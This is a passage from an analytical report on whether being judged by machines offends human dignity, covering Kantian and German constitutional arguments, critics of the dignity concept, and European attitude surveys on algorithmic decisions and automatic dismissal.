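# Dignity objections to being judged or treated by machines: the arguments and the European attitude studies

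## What automated judgement is and what "dignity" means in the objection to it

Automated judgement is any assessment of a person, or decision about one, whose content a computer system produces. Employers use it to sort applications, banks to approve credit, and some American courts to estimate whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. People object to it for many reasons, including that the system may make mistakes, favour one group over another, or work in a way that nobody can follow. The dignity objection is instead that having a machine judge a person, or care for one, fails to respect that person's dignity even if the machine gets everything right. Some who raise it add that only a human may rightly judge a human. The objection draws on Immanuel Kant's moral philosophy, Christian thought and German constitutional law. Critics think that "dignity" here is either an empty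 word or a grand name for something plainer.

Suppose that a woman applies for a post at a public agency and gets a rejection. It could have come about in any of these ways:

- (a) An officer reads her file and turns her down, using discretion. The officer decides what matters in this particular file, and how much.
- (b) An officer turns her down by applying a fixed points table: so many points for a degree, so many for each year of experience, and no interview below a certain total. The officer may not depart from the table.
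- (c) Software applies the same table to the same file and turns her down.

Moving from (a) to (b) removes discretion, and moving from (b) to (c) removes the human. Since (b) and (c) use the same table, they give the same result every time, apart from slips of arithmetic. Much of what people say against machines is already true of (b). If she complains that the process reduced her to a number, or took no interest in why she spent three years out of work, the officer with the table did that too. Her complaint is then about rigid rules, and it becomes an objection to machines only if (c) adds a new wrong or makes the old one noticeably worse.

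In *AI and the Crisis of the Self*, the legal scholar Ulgen takes from Kant a distinction that fits the first of these steps. In "determinant" judgement a person already has the rule and places the case under it, while in "reflective" judgement the person starts with the case and has to find the rule. Ulgen holds that machines cannot make reflective judgements, and gives the example of an automated system that rejects someone for a health test because the form is incomplete, where a human could ask how much the missing item matters. The example shows a loss of discretion, but a clerk under orders to reject every incomplete form would do exactly what the software does, so it belongs between (a) and (b). The claim about what machines can do is also less convincing now, because a language model can read the whole file, including the career gap and covering letter, and weigh it without a table,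 whether or not Kant would have called that reflective judgement. This would be a fourth version of the case, discretion without a human, and anyone who objects to (c) only because the table is crude should accept it.

### Assessment, decision and treatment

An assessment is a finding about the applicant, such as a score of 41 points or "not suitable". A decision settles what happens to her, in this case that she gets no interview. Treatment is how the agency deals with her along the way, including whether anyone picks up the phone and the tone of the letter. Humans can handle some of these while machines handle others. For example, a human can write a kind letter about a decision that software made, or a chatbot can pass on a decision made by a human committee.

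A decision can even have no assessment behind it. *Dignity* (Stahl, Schroeder and Rodrigues, 2023) describes the case of Ibrahim Diallo, an office worker in Los Angeles whose access card stopped working in 2017. A barrage of system-generated messages followed, with orders to disable this and revoke that, and security staff walked him out of the building, in his words, "like a thief". His line manager could find no reason for any of it, but after three weeks discovered that an employee who had since left the company had failed to approve an action. No person or machine had assessed Diallo's work. The decision was a mistake, and the humiliation lay in how he was treated, much of it by human guards.

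If the rejection in (c) takes effect as soon as the software produces it, the decision is solely automated, because no human has any real influence on it. If the software gives its total to an officer who then makes up their own mind, the decision is assisted. *A Capability Approach to worker dignity under Algorithmic Management* (Lamers, Meijerink and colleagues, 2022) describes a scale between these two in managing workers, from algorithms that give a human manager information and insight to algorithms that hold most or all of the power to decide. The tasks include screening CVs, assigning shifts, appraising performance and setting pay.

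That definition depends heavily on the word "real". An officer who confirms four hundred totals in an afternoon is formally involved in each rejection but probably has no real influence on any of them. Ulgen points to automation bias, the tendency of human operators to favour the machine's answer over their own judgement, which gives some reason to expect human involvement in assisted decisions to become nominal. European data protection law also depends on the distinction between real and nominal involvement.

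### What "dignity" refers to

For most of its history, "dignity" meant rank. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity*, it did not become an established term for the unearned worth of all persons until roughly 1830 to 1850; Samuel Johnson's 1755 dictionary defined it as "rank of elevation". The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights opens with the "inherent dignity" of every member of the human family. The older meaning survives, and arguments about dignity often go wrong because one side uses it while the other uses the newer one.

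Intrinsic dignity is the worth that every human supposedly has equally and cannot lose. In the Christian version, humans have it because God made them in his own image. In Kant's version, it comes from their rational nature and their moral autonomy, the capacity to give moral rules to oneself. Kant contrasted dignity with price. For him, a thing with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, as one pen can by another that writes as well, but a person has no equivalent, so we must always treat humanity as an end and never merely as a means.

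Historians have become wary of this account of the idea's origins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports arguments that Kant did not base the duty of respect on an inner value, and that medieval Christians wrote a lot about both dignity and the image of God but did not combine them into the modern idea. It also reports a rival origin in the natural lawyer Samuel Pufendorf, a century before Kant. For Pufendorf, people who address claims to one another treat each other as responsible beings with a certain standing, and the final retort to an insult is "I am not a Dog but a Man as well as yourself". On this view, dignity has less to do with an inner value than with being someone who can make demands and has to answer them.

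Status dignity is a person's standing in the eyes of others. Not everyone has it, and it can rise, fall or be lost. Rueda, Ausín and colleagues (2025), in *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics*, divide it into the bearing proper to high rank, the good manners that society expects, and the merit of people who act virtuously.

The philosopher Michael Rosen adds dignified treatment, which means treating people in a way that respects the dignity they have. The encyclopedia notes that few others count this as a separate sense. This report treats it separately because it is the part that an agency can get right or wrong.

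Waldron (2009), in *Dignity, Rank, and Rights*, suggests that modern human dignity keeps the idea of rank but gives everyone the same high rank. He compares it with the dignity of a judge. The law forbids contempt of court, and Poland's constitution requires that judges' pay be consistent with the dignity of their office. These rules protect a judge's status, but that status includes more than these protections. In the same way, rules against degrading treatment protect human dignity but are only part of it.

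(The labels are a trap for readers who go from one author to the next. Kadioglu Kumtepe and Riley (2024), in *Digital Dignity*, follow the philosopher Pablo Gilabert and use "status dignity" for people's sense of their own *equal* worth, which is close to the reverse of what Rueda and colleagues mean by it. Their other term, "condition dignity", stands for basic well-being. They think a state diminishes status dignity in their sense when it uses people's data, without explicit consent, to judge whether they qualify for benefits.)

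None of the rejections can take away the applicant's intrinsic dignity, but a rejection can lower her status in the eyes of people who hear of it. The software may harm her status less than the officer would. Stahl and his co-authors use Jean-Paul Sartre's idea of the gaze, in which a person comes to judge herself through how she appears to others. They argue that Diallo lost dignity because people saw him and may have taken him for a wrongdoer. When software discards a file overnight, nobody sees the applicant. She may well resent that nobody looked, and reasonably so, but this isn't a loss of standing before others, so an argument from status dignity will not capture it.

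### Objects, means and missing humans

People who press the Kantian complaint tend to speak of objectification, instrumentalisation or dehumanisation, often as if these were the same thing.

Objectification is treating a person as a thing, for instance as a mere means or as having no point of view. Rueda and colleagues define it more narrowly, as treating a person as lacking autonomy. Instrumentalisation is a form of objectification that Lamers and colleagues define as using humans as "merely means to an end". The word "merely" is essential because using someone as a means isn't wrong in itself. The agency uses every applicant to fill a post, and she uses the agency to pay her rent. It becomes wrong when her own purposes count for nothing. That could happen in any of the three versions of the case, and it's hard to see why (c) should be worse in this respect than (b).

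Dehumanisation has the least settled meaning of these words. For Lamers and colleagues it means objectifying people and denying their human attributes, and one of their examples is a rating system that turns a worker's actions and experiences into numbers or stars. For Rueda and colleagues it means the loss of human presence in a practice, and Kadioglu Kumtepe and Riley similarly write of the "erosion of distinctively human practices". The rejection in (c) is dehumanised in the sense of lost human presence, because the human has been removed. Whether it also denies the applicant's humanity is in dispute. Removing the humans from a decision does not by itself show that the applicant was treated as less than human. A cash machine replaces a bank clerk, and hardly anyone feels insulted by it. Judging people may be different from paying out banknotes, but the objector has to explain how.

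The most influential legal version of the complaint is German. The Basic Law, Germany's constitution, opens by declaring human dignity inviolable. Under a test that the jurist Günter Dürig formulated in the 1950s, the state violates dignity when it degrades a concrete human being to an object. Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, applied this "object formula" in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, which struck down a law that let the armed forces shoot down a hijacked aircraft if the hijackers meant to use it as a weapon. The court reasoned that the passengers and crew had no influence on what was happening, and that the state would be killing them "as a means to save others", which would deny them the worth that belongs to every human, even if they were about to die anyway.

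In the same judgment, the court found no violation of dignity in shooting down a plane with only the attackers on board, because holding people to the consequences of their own choices means taking them seriously as subjects. Under the formula, a violation therefore depends on whether public authority calls into question a person's "quality as a conscious subject" or their status as a legal subject, not on how much harm the state does to them. The court added that this can be decided only case by case.

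The court's reasoning has mixed implications for the applicant. A rejection based on what she did and wrote resembles the attackers' case, at least in form, because it responds to her own conduct. A rejection she could not foresee, influence or contest is closer to the passengers' case, though far less grave. But the court's reasoning did not depend on the involvement of machines. The defence minister or a deputy, both human, would have given the order to shoot, and the court still found objectification. Anyone who wants to use the formula against (c) but not (b) therefore needs a further premise, perhaps that only a human can recognise someone as a subject, or that handing her file to software is already a refusal to recognise her as one.

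### Telling a dignity objection from its neighbours

Most complaints about automated judgement are not about dignity, even when people phrase them that way. If the applicant has seven years of experience and the software counted one, that is an error. If the table takes off points for career breaks, and women in her field take more breaks than men, that is bias. If nobody will tell her the total or how the software arrived at it, her complaint is about opacity. If the software went through her social media accounts, her complaint is about privacy. These complaints are all serious, quite possibly more serious than any about dignity, but a correction would answer each of them: counting the years properly, changing the table, showing her the points, or using only what is in her file.

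This suggests asking whether she would still complain if the machine were accurate and unbiased and came with an explanation she could follow. If she would, she may have a dignity objection; otherwise, she was complaining about error, bias or opacity. Because of (b), we should also ask whether she would say the same to the officer with the table.

Diallo's case is a weak objection to machines by this test. If the company really had decided to dismiss him and the system had told everyone why, the only remaining complaint would be that two guards walked him to the door, which a human manager could also have ordered. Stahl and his co-authors reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They accept that such an experience can take away someone's sense of dignity, but they think the concept is unnecessary here because it is obvious that no employer should treat people like criminals on account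 of an opaque system.

Autonomy is harder to subtract than the other concerns. In one sense, the applicant loses autonomy because she had no say in whether software would handle her file, and the agency could fix this by letting her opt out. But on the Kantian view, dignity rests on autonomy. Ulgen, for example, defines respectful treatment as treatment that leaves people's autonomy and rational capacity undiminished. If we remove every concern about autonomy in that sense, a Kantian has no objection left. So the test can separate dignity from a lack of options, but it cannot separate dignity from autonomy in Kant's sense and should not try to.

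Explanations raise a similar problem. Arguably, the agency owes the applicant reasons because she is the kind of being who can weigh them and answer back. If so, explaining the decision is part of respecting her, and a test that assumes she has been given an explanation leaves out part of the dignity objection. The test will therefore miss some complaints that do concern dignity. It also doesn't show whether the complaints that pass are good ones. An objection that remains after all the corrections might be a moral insight or ordinary discomfort with something new, and people who tell a survey that they dislike the idea of a machine judging them could have either in mind.

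### The charge that the word is empty

Some critics doubt that the concept of dignity adds anything. In a 2003 editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, the bioethicist Ruth Macklin called it a useless concept that "means no more than respect for persons or their autonomy". Five years later, the psychologist Steven Pinker made a broader case against it in *The Stupidity of Dignity*, published in The New Republic. He was responding to a 555-page volume on dignity from the US President's Council on Bioethics, which he read as an attempt to block useful medicine on religious grounds. Pinker argued that dignity is relative, because what counts as undignified varies with time and place; fungible, because people regularly give it up for other things, as when they agree to a colonoscopy; and potentially harmful, because despots and censors also act in its name. All that remained, in his view,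 was people's interest in being seen as dignified, which deserved some respect, but only as an application of the principle of autonomy.

Much of this counts against status dignity but not against intrinsic dignity. The colonoscopy patient gives up composure for an hour but remains everyone's equal. Still, the point about trading applies fairly well to automated judgement. Many applicants might prefer an answer from software tonight to a courteous letter from a human in six weeks. If so, human attention is one good among others to them and has limited weight, though they would still give something up by making the trade.

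Rueda and colleagues extend this criticism of "dignity" to AI. They note that the European Union's AI Act mentions dignity six times and never defines it. Writers have invoked dignity both for and against care robots for the elderly. Rueda and colleagues grant that the word may sometimes be a slogan with campaigning advantages, and say that at other times people use it to mean equality, non-discrimination, autonomy or the avoidance of harm. They advise using the most concrete argument available. Stahl and his co-authors describe a test of whether the word is needed, which they credit to critics such as Macklin. The test is to delete the word and see what is lost. If someone praises a robot for "maintaining independence and dignity" in old people, deleting "and dignity" leaves the benefit unchanged.

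The applicant can reword her complaint without "dignity". "Software rejected me, and that violated my dignity" becomes "software rejected me, and no human considered my file", which is still a complaint and a more definite one. This supports the critics, since it shows that she can do without the word. Whether it weakens the objection itself is less clear, because the reworded complaint is not about error, bias or opacity either.

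Critics have disputed Macklin's stronger claim, that autonomy can replace dignity entirely. *The death of dignity is greatly exaggerated*, a 2020 review of the responses to her editorial, finds that some of them misread her and attacked strawmen, but others are better. *Human Dignity as a Component of a Long-Lasting and Widespread Conceptual Construct* argues that the replacement works only if respecting people's worth is the same as respecting their autonomy. If it were, voluntary slavery and dire poverty would not in themselves offend against dignity, which only some libertarians would accept. The same strategy would also eliminate rights, since they too could be paraphrased away. *Dignity as recognition respect* argues that dignity can extend even to infants in hard medical cases, who have no autonomy to respect. These replies seem right, but they are of limited help to the applicant,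 because she is a fully autonomous adult and is not enslaved.

In The New Republic, Pinker accused defenders of dignity of contradicting themselves by saying both that slavery is wrong because it takes away someone's dignity and that nothing can take dignity away. Rueda and colleagues raise the same problem for critics of AI, asking how a machine could threaten intrinsic dignity if it is inviolable. Their charitable answer is that someone who speaks of a violation most likely means that a person was treated "as if" they had no dignity, though they still had it. The Bundesverfassungsgericht made the same distinction in 2006, when it held that no one can lose their dignity and that only the right to respect that follows from it can be violated.

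Waldron, with Pinker's complaint in mind, explains why this is not just a trick. Jeremy Bentham mocked defenders of natural rights for saying that men are born free and then protesting that so many were born into slavery. But in a slave society a man can be legally free and still be held as a slave, perhaps because somebody enslaved him by mistake. Calling him "free" states his status and also demands that others respect it. "Dignity" can be used in the same way.

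The reply shows only that the concept is coherent. On its account, violating the applicant's dignity means treating her as if she lacked a worth that she has, but this doesn't settle which acts are violations. An officer who adds up her points on a pocket calculator presumably doesn't violate her dignity, so the objector has to explain why it would be a violation for a machine to do the same calculation without the officer.

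## What Europeans tell surveys about being judged by machines

In January 2018 the Allensbach institute, a German polling organisation, interviewed 1,221 people aged 16 and over face to face for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a private foundation. Interviewers showed them two figures with speech bubbles and asked which came closer to their own view. The first figure preferred algorithms to humans as judges, because algorithms make factual decisions that are the same for everyone. The second agreed that algorithms perhaps decide factually, but felt uneasy about computers making such decisions and preferred humans. Fischer and Petersen (2018), in *Was Deutschland über Algorithmen weiß und denkt*, report that 79% sided with the second figure and 6% with the first. Age and schooling affected most of the other answers in the survey but made no real difference to this one.

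The foundation put the same choice to 10,960 people aged 14 to 65 that autumn, in an online survey that ran from 18 September to 1 October in all 28 countries then in the European Union. *What Europe Knows and Thinks About Algorithms* (Grzymek and Puntschuh, 2019) gives the wording in English. One statement began "I prefer that algorithms judge me instead of humans", because they "make more objective decisions that are the same for everyone". The other began "Algorithms might be objective, but I feel uneasy if computers make decisions about me", and ended by preferring humans. Overall, 64% preferred humans, 16% preferred algorithms, and the remaining fifth took neither side. In the six largest countries, the majority for humans ranged from 54% in the United Kingdom to 71%.

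Since no large country went above 71%, the German figure must have dropped by at least eight points between January and the autumn, although the wording was almost the same. Germans may have changed their minds, but it's more likely that the method changed the answers, since people now typed them into a website instead of giving them to an interviewer, and nobody over 65 took part. The answers to another pair of questions also suggest this. In January, 36% of Germans expected more risks than opportunities from decisions based on algorithms, and 18% expected more opportunities. In the autumn, online, more Germans expected "benefits" than "problems". Grzymek and Puntschuh thought that either the new words or a real shift of opinion could explain the reversal. Four years later Allensbach went back to the original words and method, and *Was Deutschland über Algorithmen und Künstliche Intelligenz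 weiß und denkt* (Overdiek and Petersen, 2022) reports 36% for risks and 21% for opportunities, almost the same as in 2018. So the reversal was probably mostly due to the method. Both methods found a majority for the human judge, but its exact size isn't very reliable.

There is also no trend data for the 79% result. The 2022 survey, with 1,090 interviews, repeated many of the 2018 questions, but Overdiek and Petersen give no new figure for the forced choice. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Bessere Kita Platzvergabe durch Algorithmen* (2021) reports a wave in between, in November 2020, when Allensbach interviewed 1,286 people, mainly about whether software should help allocate daycare places. The 79% figure dates from 2018, well before the AI systems that most people now have in mind.

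### What someone who picks the human has agreed to

The second statement combines the claim that the machine is objective with a rejection of it, which is close to asking whether people would still object if the machine were accurate and unbiased. This wording seems well suited to the dignity objection, but respondents could only accept or reject the statement as a whole. Someone who thinks algorithms are biased, and would happily accept an unbiased one, therefore had to choose the human.

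Many respondents were probably in that position. In the same German survey, 13% agreed that algorithms decide more justly than humans, 17% that their decisions are easier to follow, and 55% that algorithms are easy to manipulate. From a list of nine terms they might connect with "algorithm", 20% chose "fair decisions" and 7% chose "infallible". Across the EU, 11% linked algorithms with fair decisions and 25% with accurate ones. The statement was worded to concede the machine's objectivity, but it's doubtful that most of those who chose it would have conceded this themselves.

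The statement also mentions unease. Earlier in the interview, Allensbach had asked an open question about what came to mind at the word "algorithm". Nearly half (45%) had no clear answer, 18% mentioned mathematics and 9% computers. Fischer and Petersen had thought that many people might bring up privacy or express unease, but found that they did not. The unease in the forced choice may still be real, since a person can have no feelings about a technical term and strong ones about a computer turning down their job application. But nobody knows how many respondents would have called themselves uneasy if the statement had not mentioned it.

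Another problem is that the two statements may differ in more than whether a human or a machine decides. The first speech bubble fits version (c) of the rejected applicant's case fairly well, the software with the points table, since its decisions are "the same for everyone". The second refers only to "humans", and most people who read it will presumably imagine someone like the officer in (a), who can ask about the gap in the applicant's CV. If so, the 79% chose a human with discretion over a machine with a rigid rule. To separate the two preferences, the survey would have needed a third figure, a human who applies the table and may not depart from it.

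The German interviewers had also told people that algorithms are the rules computer programs follow. That description fits the points table, but hardly a language model that reads the whole covering letter. The answers therefore don't show whether the same people would have refused to be judged by a language model.

Many respondents knew little about algorithms. In Germany 56% had never heard of them or said they knew hardly anything about them, and across the EU 48% did not know what an algorithm is. Fischer and Petersen call most of their results spontaneous reactions, not settled opinions, and a small experiment inside the survey supports this. Half the sample saw a list of sixteen uses of algorithms before estimating how strongly algorithms would affect their daily lives in ten years, and the other half saw it afterwards. Of those who saw the list first, 61% expected a strong effect,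 compared with 48% of the others. Respondents whose expectations depended this much on seeing a list had probably not thought about the subject for long.

Of the Europeans who said they knew "a lot" about algorithms, 60% would still rather have a human make decisions about them, against 64% of all respondents. Yet 71% of the same group thought that decisions by algorithm bring more benefits than problems. Since 60 and 71 add up to 131, at least 31% of the group must have held both views. The group is small (8% of the sample, perhaps 900 people) and rated its own knowledge, but this is the best evidence in the Bertelsmann surveys that the preference for humans is more than fear of the unfamiliar. Similarly, in the German data, people who had at least a rough idea of how algorithms work agreed with more of both the positive and the negative statements than the average respondent did.

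### "Only a number"

Interviewers in the German survey showed people sixteen statements about algorithms and asked which they agreed with. 54% agreed that algorithms lead to the individual being only a number, a statement that comes close to the language of dignity. Slightly more agreed that algorithms give programmers a lot of power over others (57%), that they let companies collect too much data (56%), and that they are easy to manipulate. The most popular positive statement, that algorithms save time, came fifth with 51%.

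The survey's own analysis gives reason not to read the 54% as the share of Germans who hold a dignity objection. Fischer and Petersen ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that shows which answers tend to go together. They expected several clusters of complaint, perhaps one about power and another about privacy, but all the negative statements fell into a single factor, meaning that people who picked one tended to pick the others too. They found no finer structure that would separate different motives. A person who agreed with "only a number" may have meant exactly that, or may have disliked algorithms and picked the negative statements for that reason.

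Sorting the respondents instead of the statements helps a little. Fischer and Petersen divided them into five groups by their patterns of answers. One group, 17% of the sample, rejected algorithms across the board and denied that they were useful. Its members may have a dignity objection, but they have so many other objections that one can't tell. Another group, 19% of the sample, granted the practical advantages but still picked more negative statements than usual. Fischer and Petersen describe this group's view, that algorithms are good for whoever uses them and bad in principle, as resigned or even cynical. A dignity objection would look roughly like this, although few in the group believed that algorithms judge people more objectively, so they were not conceding much on bias. Fischer and Petersen also warn that the boundaries between the groups are fluid and that small changes would have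 moved those boundaries.

In their conclusion, the two authors write that Germans worry about others gaining power over them and information about them while they become the object of decisions they can hardly follow. German readers will recognise the constitutional court's object formula here, but "object" is the authors' word. Respondents could not have chosen dignity, respect or anything similar, because no such term was among the nine offered in Germany or the ten in the EU survey. Even in the authors' sentence, being an object has a lot to do with other people's power and with opacity, which are grounds for complaint regardless of dignity.

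### Which decisions people want to keep for humans

Opposition depends heavily on what the machine is deciding. Allensbach asked its German respondents about each of the sixteen uses. They could answer that a computer should decide alone, that a computer should make suggestions and a human decide, or that a human should decide without any suggestions. For managing warehouse space, 57% would let the computer decide alone. Opinion split almost evenly on spelling and grammar checks. But 40% did not want a computer even to make suggestions for diagnosing an illness, 49% for preselecting job applicants, and 54% for estimating whether an offender will commit another crime.

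Fischer and Petersen find these refusals hard to explain rationally, since a suggestion from software could make hiring less arbitrary or catch a missed diagnosis. They suspect that people need a human to deal with important matters personally. A simpler explanation is that people are most cautious where a mistake would do the most harm. Being judged and having a lot at stake usually come together, and they are hard to separate in the 2018 list. They are also hard to separate in a survey of Europeans aged 18 to 30 by the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, cited by Overdiek and Petersen, in which 36.3% felt comfortable with AI issuing parking tickets and 18.8% with AI opening criminal proceedings. Criminal proceedings are both a graver judgement than a parking ticket and a much bigger threat.

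In the 2022 list, 70% of respondents wanted a computer to make suggestions for the early detection of natural disasters, with a human deciding, even though a missed flood can kill hundreds of people. The stakes are far lower in allocating daycare places, which some German centres already do with a program called KitaMatch, yet 63% wanted humans to do this alone, without a computer's suggestions. If people were thinking only about the harm a mistake could do, they should have been more open to suggestions on daycare places than on disasters. The difference may be that allocating places ranks one family's claim above another's, which a flood warning does not do. Most respondents also wanted humans alone to estimate the risk that parents are mistreating their children (61%) and to watch over patients in nursing homes (66%).

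This suggests a dignity objection but doesn't establish one. Parents who want a human to allocate the places may just want someone with the discretion to make an exception for them. They may also think that computers are good at measuring rainfall but bad at understanding families, which is a view about accuracy.

Overdiek and Petersen think they see people gradually getting used to automation. Eleven of the uses appeared in identical form in 2018 and 2022, and for ten of them more people in 2022 were willing to let a computer decide alone. Acceptance of automatic face recognition in public places rose from 36% in 2018 to 40% in 2020 and 51% in 2022, and acceptance of automatic news selection rose from 33% to 45%. People accepted automation more readily where they already knew it was in use. But fewer than a third would let a computer assess creditworthiness or preselect applicants on its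 own, although support for letting it make suggestions in both cases had risen by more than ten points.

Over the same four years, the share of Germans who connected "algorithm" with fair decisions fell from 20% to 15%, so a growing belief that algorithms are fair doesn't explain the weaker refusal. Germans seem to have become used to the machines without thinking better of their judgement. A critic such as Pinker, who holds that what counts as undignified varies with time, would expect refusal to weaken through mere exposure. But this gives the critic only limited support, because people also get used to things that really are wrong.

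Most people in these surveys were answering hypothetically, as far as they knew. In 2022, 10% said they had felt disadvantaged by a selection or decision that a computer made, and 11% said they knew someone who had.

Survey answers change depending on whether the question says "algorithm" or "artificial intelligence". In 2022 Allensbach used the first term with 523 people and the second with 567. "Artificial intelligence" made 53% think of loss of control, compared with 38% for "algorithm", and 48% think of danger, compared with 36%. But it also made more people think of progress (73% compared with 54%). The two groups gave much the same answers about risks and opportunities, so the word seems to affect the feelings people report more than their overall verdict. The difference is still a reason for caution when comparing the 2018 surveys, which asked about algorithms, with later ones that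 ask about AI.

### Accurate decisions and automatic dismissal

The largest survey here is one of the latter kind. Eurobarometer is the European Commission's regular programme of opinion polls. Between 25 April and 22 May 2024 its interviewers questioned 26,415 people in the 27 member states about technology at work, and Eurobarometer's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2024) sets out the results. Respondents said how positively or negatively they saw the use of "digital technologies, including Artificial Intelligence" for eight activities:

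| Activity | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Improving workers' safety and security | 67% | 25% |
| Allocating tasks or managing shifts | 49% | 44% |
| Handling workers' personal data | 44% | 49% |
| Gathering additional information on applicants | 43% | 50% |
| Selecting applicants | 36% | 57% |
| Assessing workers' performance | 36% | 57% |
| Monitoring workers | 31% | 63% |
| Automatically firing workers | 16% | 78% |

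Fifty-four percent of respondents viewed automatic firing very negatively. In the same interviews, 74% considered it important to prohibit fully automated decisions in the workplace. Yet 53% agreed that robots and AI can be used to make accurate decisions at work, while 38% disagreed.

Defenders of the dignity objection will want to argue that many Europeans believe machines can decide accurately and still don't want them to fire anyone, so their complaint must be about something other than accuracy. The figures support the first part of this argument. If 53% believe machines can make accurate decisions and 78% dislike automatic firing, at least 31% of Europeans must hold both views, and the true share could be as high as 53%. For selecting applicants, the same calculation guarantees an overlap of only 10%.

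This group concedes rather little, however. They agreed that robots and AI "can be used to make accurate decisions in the workplace", which doesn't commit them to believing that machines usually do so, that they do so better than a manager, or that the decisions are about people. Someone could agree while thinking of stock levels, or of a surgical robot, which Eurobarometer had mentioned as an example a little earlier, and still believe that a machine would be hopeless at telling a lazy employee from a sick one. Their objection to automatic firing would then be about accuracy after all.

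The item on firing is hard to interpret because hardly anybody likes firing. Eurobarometer gives no figure for dismissal by a human manager, or by a manager who has to dismiss everyone below a certain score, so one can't say how much of the 78% is due to the machine. The word "automatically" may also have affected the answers, since it suggests a dismissal with no warning and no one to appeal to. The items on selecting applicants and assessing performance are a better guide to what people think about being judged, since neither involves a punishment. A smaller majority, 57%, opposes the machine there, and more than a third are in favour. The 78% is therefore not a good estimate of the share of Europeans who object to a machine judging them.

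Men, people with more education and people with fewer money worries take a more positive view of most of the activities, but not of automatic firing. Only 16% of men and 16% of women viewed it positively, and people with more education or fewer money worries were no more favourable than others. Younger people were somewhat more favourable, as they were towards the other activities. The lack of differences by education and money worries may count in the objector's favour, because an objection that came mainly from not understanding the technology, or from being worse off, ought to produce them.

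General attitudes to the technology do not explain the refusals either. Most people had a positive view of robots and AI in the workplace, but they disliked particular things that an employer might do with them. In Eurobarometer surveys, the share with a positive view was 61% in March 2017 and 62% in 2024. Over the same period, the share who thought that these technologies would destroy more jobs than they created fell by eight points to 66%.

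### How many want a ban

These surveys report three very different numbers for how many Europeans would forbid decisions that a machine makes alone.

| Survey | Who answered | What they answered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer and Petersen, Germany, January 2018 | Only people who already wanted stronger controls on algorithms | Which proposed controls they supported | 73% |
| Grzymek and Puntschuh, EU, autumn 2018 | Everyone | Which of seven controls they supported | 28% |
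| Eurobarometer, EU, spring 2024 | Everyone | How important a prohibition would be as a rule for the workplace | 74% "very" or "somewhat" important |

The 73% who wanted a ban come to about 46% of all Germans in the survey. Fischer and Petersen present the 73% as a share of respondents, but Grzymek and Puntschuh explain in a footnote that the question went only to the 63% of the sample who had already called for stronger controls. In the same subgroup, 10% wanted a complete ban on algorithms, including those that only assist a human, or about 6% of the whole sample. The true figures could be slightly higher, because a few of the people who skipped the question might have said yes.

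Everyone in the EU survey answered the question, and 28% supported banning decisions made by computers alone. Half instead chose the right to a second opinion from a human who could correct the computer's decision. Many people who prefer a human judge to an algorithm evidently want somebody to turn to when the algorithm goes wrong, rather than a ban on it. Whether a right to a second opinion would also satisfy someone with a dignity objection is a separate question.

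In the 2024 survey, respondents rated how important five rules were "in addressing risks and maximizing the benefits" of technology at work, and 74% called the prohibition important. All five rules scored between 72% and 82%, with protecting workers' privacy highest and limiting automated monitoring lowest. Most people will call every protection on a list important if they all sound sensible and they don't have to choose between them, so the 74% doesn't measure support for a ban. A stricter measure is the 40% who called the prohibition very important. That is much closer to the 46% in Germany, though this may be a coincidence, because one question was about work and the other about algorithms in general.

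Poland's results show how little the 2018 and 2024 questions have in common. In 2018 Poland had the highest support for a ban among the six largest EU countries, at 38%. In 2024 Poland and Croatia had the highest share in the EU of people who said that a prohibition was *not* important, at 26%. Polish opinion may have changed in six years, but the different questions are at least as plausible a cause. The 2018 survey asked people to pick controls for all decisions, while the 2024 survey asked them to rate controls for decisions at work.

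### Where the refusal is strongest

The French are the most consistently sceptical. In 2018, 21% of them called algorithms scary, seven times the share in Poland. 46% wanted only humans to diagnose illness, compared with 38% across the EU, and 37% wanted only humans to preselect job applicants, compared with 27% across the EU. In 2024 the French were again the most negative about using technology to select applicants, with 67% viewing it negatively. Only 41% of them thought that robots and AI can be used to make accurate decisions at work, so they may well object because they expect errors.

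The Finnish and Polish results suggest that people may reject automatic firing because they expect the machine to be wrong, but the Romanian results don't fit. Finland had by far the largest share of people who denied that the technology can decide accurately (64%), and 93% of Finns disliked automatic firing. In Poland, 70% believed in accurate decisions, and a third had a positive view of automatic firing, the highest share in the EU. Only 43% of Romanians believed in accurate decisions, yet 28% approved of automatic firing, the second-highest share. National averages also can't show an individual's reasons.

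The British were the least reluctant in 2018, with the smallest majority for a human judge. 22% preferred the algorithm, compared with 13% to 16% in the other large countries. They were also the least informed. A quarter had never heard of algorithms, and Grzymek and Puntschuh comment that their favourable opinion does not appear well-founded. But the Poles were favourable too, and they knew more about algorithms than people in almost any other country surveyed, so knowledge explains little about which countries are reluctant. The 2024 survey covered only EU member states, so it has no British figures.

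Denmark is perhaps the clearest evidence that the objection is more than a fear of technology. Some 86% of Danes see robots and AI in the workplace positively, the highest share in the EU, and more than half disagree that they steal people's jobs. But 76% of Danes disapprove of using digital technology to monitor workers, and 94% disapprove of using it to fire them automatically. In Sweden, which is nearly as enthusiastic about AI at work, the figures are 80% and 95%. Among Swedes, 68% approve of using the technology to gather extra information about job applicants, but only 45% approve of using it to select them.

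## Being treated as an individual and not as a number

Many Germans told Allensbach in 2018 that algorithms make the individual "only a number". To turn that phrase into an argument, an objector needs something like this:

1. Respecting people requires judging them on who they are.
2. A statistical system judges people on what others with similar traits did.
3. So a statistical system that judges people fails to respect them.

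The writer Jamie Susskind, quoted by Koplin, Johnston and colleagues (2024) in *Ethics of artificial intelligence in embryo assessment*, says that people who face a judge, an employer or a mortgage lender want that person to see them as they are, and not as "mere bundles of shared traits". If this objection is sound, better software can't answer it. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017) points out that it would challenge the existence of algorithmic decision-making, because such systems, by design, don't treat people as individuals.

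The second premise accurately describes the risk scores that many American courts use. *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* (Jorgensen, 2021) sets out the reasoning behind them. If a certain share of past defendants with the same features as this one were arrested again, the court takes that share as its confidence that this defendant will be too. Parole boards in Chicago began working this way in 1933, using nine groups of inmates with a rearrest rate for each.

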